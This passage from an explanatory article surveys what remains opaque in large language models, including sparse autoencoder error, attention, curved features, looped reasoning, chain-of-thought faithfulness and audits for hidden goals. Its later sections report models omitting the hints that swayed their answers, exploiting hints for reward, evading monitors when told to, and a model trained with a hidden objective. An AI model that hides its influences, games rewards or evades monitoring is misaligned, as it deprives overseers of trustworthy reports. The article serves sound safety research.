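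They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend routine random baselines and better measures of abstraction. The result also bears on the sparse transformer, whose neurons scored 0.866 on a similar automated test, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction error. Both models were trained, so the comparison shows that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. The neurons take part in the computation by design, regardless of the score.

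Interventions on behaviour can succeed even on random language models, though these models have no learned behaviour, such as naming state capitals, to redirect. Alignment maps succeeded on them because training had adjusted the maps until the swaps gave the desired answers. Lindsey and colleagues, who redirected a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, trained their transcoder features only to reproduce the model's activity and chose the groups of features before testing the swap. Their result is therefore much harder to explain as a product of the method.

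## Which parts of large generative systems remain opaque?

Researchers showed that they understood one step of one computation in a language model by changing its answer from Austin to Sacramento. Nobody has shown that level of understanding for most of what large models do. Sometimes no method exists, sometimes the method works only on small models, and sometimes the people who want an explanation can't get the model's weights.

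### What the dictionaries leave out

Reconstruction error is the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to rebuild. Researchers report either the share of the activations' variance that the SAE misses or how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that the published figures for this "dark matter" aren't interchangeable.

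Estimates of how much of a model's performance an SAE preserves depend heavily on the measure. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. On one common score, it preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. But the baseline for that score is a model with its activations set to zero, which predicts so badly that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an equally good model. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

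Explained variance can also be misleading, because in many language models a few activations are enormous and lie almost entirely along one direction. An SAE can score well by reproducing that direction alone. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction. The two figures are consistent because the variance outside that direction is only about 0.11 per cent of the total, and a third of that is about 0.04 per cent. When they removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside it fell by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models they tested.

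Bigger dictionaries may not close the gap entirely. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling formulas fitted much better if they assumed some error that never disappears. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of it, and they think this half includes features the SAE has yet to learn. In the middle layers, the other half stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. A new SAE trained on this half reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features. This half also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Using SAE features from earlier parts of the network reduced it somewhat, but a better search for the active features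 hardly helped.

Researchers disagree about where the losses are worst. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The SAEs explained a high share of the variance almost everywhere, but inserting them did more damage at the attention outputs than in the residual stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found more damage in the residual stream with *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. One team recorded attention outputs before the layer's last linear step and the other after it, which may explain part of the disagreement.

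A small error wouldn't prove that the features are right, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions could change only slightly during training. The language model performed about as well with these nearly untrained directions as with fully trained ones, and sometimes better.

### Why attention looks where it does

An attention pattern shows which earlier tokens a model attended to, but not why, and it may not show which tokens mattered. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace that found little correlation between attention weights and the importance of the inputs. The attribution graphs for Claude took attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the right option in a multiple-choice question.

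Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) gives each earlier position a score before the softmax. The score depends on the activation at the position that is looking, called the query, and the activation at the position it might look at, called the key. If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

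score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) + bias and error terms.

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position. The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are the features' directions after the head's query and key weights, respectively, transform them.

For the question about the end of the Second World War, the important heads attended more to positions with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Interventions that weakened these features on option B and added them to another option supported this account. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain why 1945 had the "correct answer" features, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

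In another case, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one, only in the input to these heads' queries, changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected that the model might recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

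Explanations of attention are still incomplete. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the number of feature pairs can grow quadratically. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single score has 10,000 terms. The softmax also makes the attention to one position depend on the scores of the others, so a full explanation has to cover those positions too. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find what kept attention off the other positions. They also had to edit 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to change its behaviour, probably because other heads compensated when a few stopped attending.

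Changing a model or dividing it up differently may make it easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make attention sparse, and can then name the features behind a single attention link. The resulting explanations apply to the retrained model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and split its weight matrices into simple pieces. They train the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. Many of the resulting attention pieces span several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only fragments of them. The model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters.

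### Features that are not single directions

SAEs rely on the assumption that each concept has its own direction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier findings that don't fit this assumption, including circular features in the language models Mistral and Llama and, in small recurrent networks, "onion-like" features that no linear subspace contains.

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE represents it with twelve evenly spaced directions. If only one direction can be active at a time, the rebuilt point is off by up to 26 per cent of the circle's radius. Doubling the number of directions halves the error. If two neighbouring directions can be active together, the SAE rebuilds every point exactly. But the researcher then has twelve features with names like "around three o'clock", and nothing in the list shows that they form a circle.

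A curved feature can be missing from the explanation even when there is no reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error will remain however large the dictionary grows. The constant part of the error that Engels and colleagues found may come from curved features, or from something else, such as dense activity that no short list of features can describe. McDougall and colleagues list the search for "truly nonlinear features" as an open problem. Researchers have found particular circles and number subspaces by looking for them, but they have no general method for finding shapes they haven't thought of.

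### Computation spread over many steps

An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. A programming agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, run commands and read the results before it finishes, and a mistake at the end may result from a decision near the beginning. Drawing a graph for every token wouldn't be enough, because someone would still have to connect the graphs. If each graph had a 99 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the chance that all the graphs in a chain of 500 were right would be less than 1 per cent.

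Tool calls are easier to inspect because a log records each command and its result exactly, though not why the model ran the command. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. McDougall and colleagues list "what is actually going on when a model uses chain of thought" among their open questions.

Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A looped transformer runs through its layers several times before it produces each token, so a network with 60 layers and four loops can take 240 sequential steps per token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

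Diffusion models are a modest precedent for interpreting looped models, because they also run one network many times. In Stable Diffusion XL, the active features changed slowly after the first few steps. But the intermediate results of a reasoning problem may change completely from one loop to the next, which would make them harder to follow.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A model's written reasoning seems to supply the missing explanation for its answer. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

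Researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of honesty. The team also used reinforcement learning in settings where the model learned to exploit hints for reward, and it mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

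Young repeated the test on 12 models with open weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 per cent of the runs with a hint. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. Across all models, it was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and next lowest for those that encouraged the model to agree with the user (53.9 per cent).

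The rates are imprecise because they depend on how the cases are classified. Three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and two of them agreed barely more than chance would predict on the hints that invited agreement. Young also reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, and suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning.

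Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Every version of the test checks only for a hint the researcher planted, so a model that mentions it may still leave out other influences.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra behaved better than its predecessor, and the company found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. OpenAI concludes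 that researchers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on what it writes.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence even when it doesn't fully explain an answer. Young attributes a version of this argument to Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor needs the text to correlate with misbehaviour but not to mirror the whole computation. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 10 per cent of its answers, mentions the hint in 40 per cent of those, and falsely claims to have used it in 1 per cent of the rest. A mention is then strong evidence that the model used the hint, raising the probability from 10 to about 82 per cent, while the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't, lowering the probability to about 6 per cent.

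According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that monitoring written reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was expanding the practice. The value of this evidence depends on how models are trained, because rewarding reasoning that looks harmless could make admissions of misbehaviour rare without changing the behaviour itself.

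### Motives, and what an audit can miss

People who worry about a model's motives usually want to confirm that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. A feature labelled "deception" doesn't settle the question. It may be active because the model is processing a crime novel, and when it is inactive, the model may still be deceiving someone through activity that the feature dictionary misses or splits among narrower features.

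A second dictionary might contain features that the first one lacks. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations of the small model GPT-2 from different random starting points, then ranked the features by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was again the main direction, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of features. With that direction removed, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. But only 44 to 68 per cent of all features did, so failing to find a suspicious feature in one dictionary says little about whether the others contain it.

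Auditing experiments address this by giving a model a hidden property for investigators to find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This is encouraging for audits with full access, although the successful teams did not rely on interpretability alone. McDougall and colleagues still consider it an open question whether SAEs can reveal deceptive planning or hidden goals.

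Auditors could estimate the risk of missing an objective by running more experiments of this kind. If they found all ten of ten planted objectives, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure would apply only to objectives like the planted ones, and a goal that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find.

Claims that something is present in a model are easier to support than claims that it is absent. The J-space experiment on blackmail showed that recognising the test was one cause of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but it did not rule out others. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra bases its conclusions on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, for instance, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor. The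 overview cites no evidence from the model's internal activations, so its conclusion that Astra is better aligned is about how the model acts in tests.

### What it would take to open them

Causes of opacity differ in what would remove them. Where more computing power would not help, researchers are missing a method. The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error seems to be such a case, because it did not shrink as dictionaries grew. Researchers also seem to lack methods for analyzing curved features of unknown shape and the connections between thousands of reasoning steps, and for proving that a motive is absent.

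Other parts remain opaque because analyzing them is expensive. A cross-layer transcoder, the tool behind the attribution graphs for Claude, connects every layer to all later ones, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained such transcoders only for the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Anthropic built one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the limit depends partly on budget. A larger budget may not be enough to scale up the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, because nobody yet knows whether it works on models thousands of times larger than theirs.

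Lack of access affects outsiders most. Anyone can download the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, along with SAEs and transcoders for them (Google DeepMind, 2025). People outside OpenAI can study GPT-6 Astra only through its outputs or through surrogate models that imitate them. Auditors who were given the weights could use existing methods, but they would still need better ones. OpenAI has all of Astra's weights and still says that it needs better ways to audit the model.
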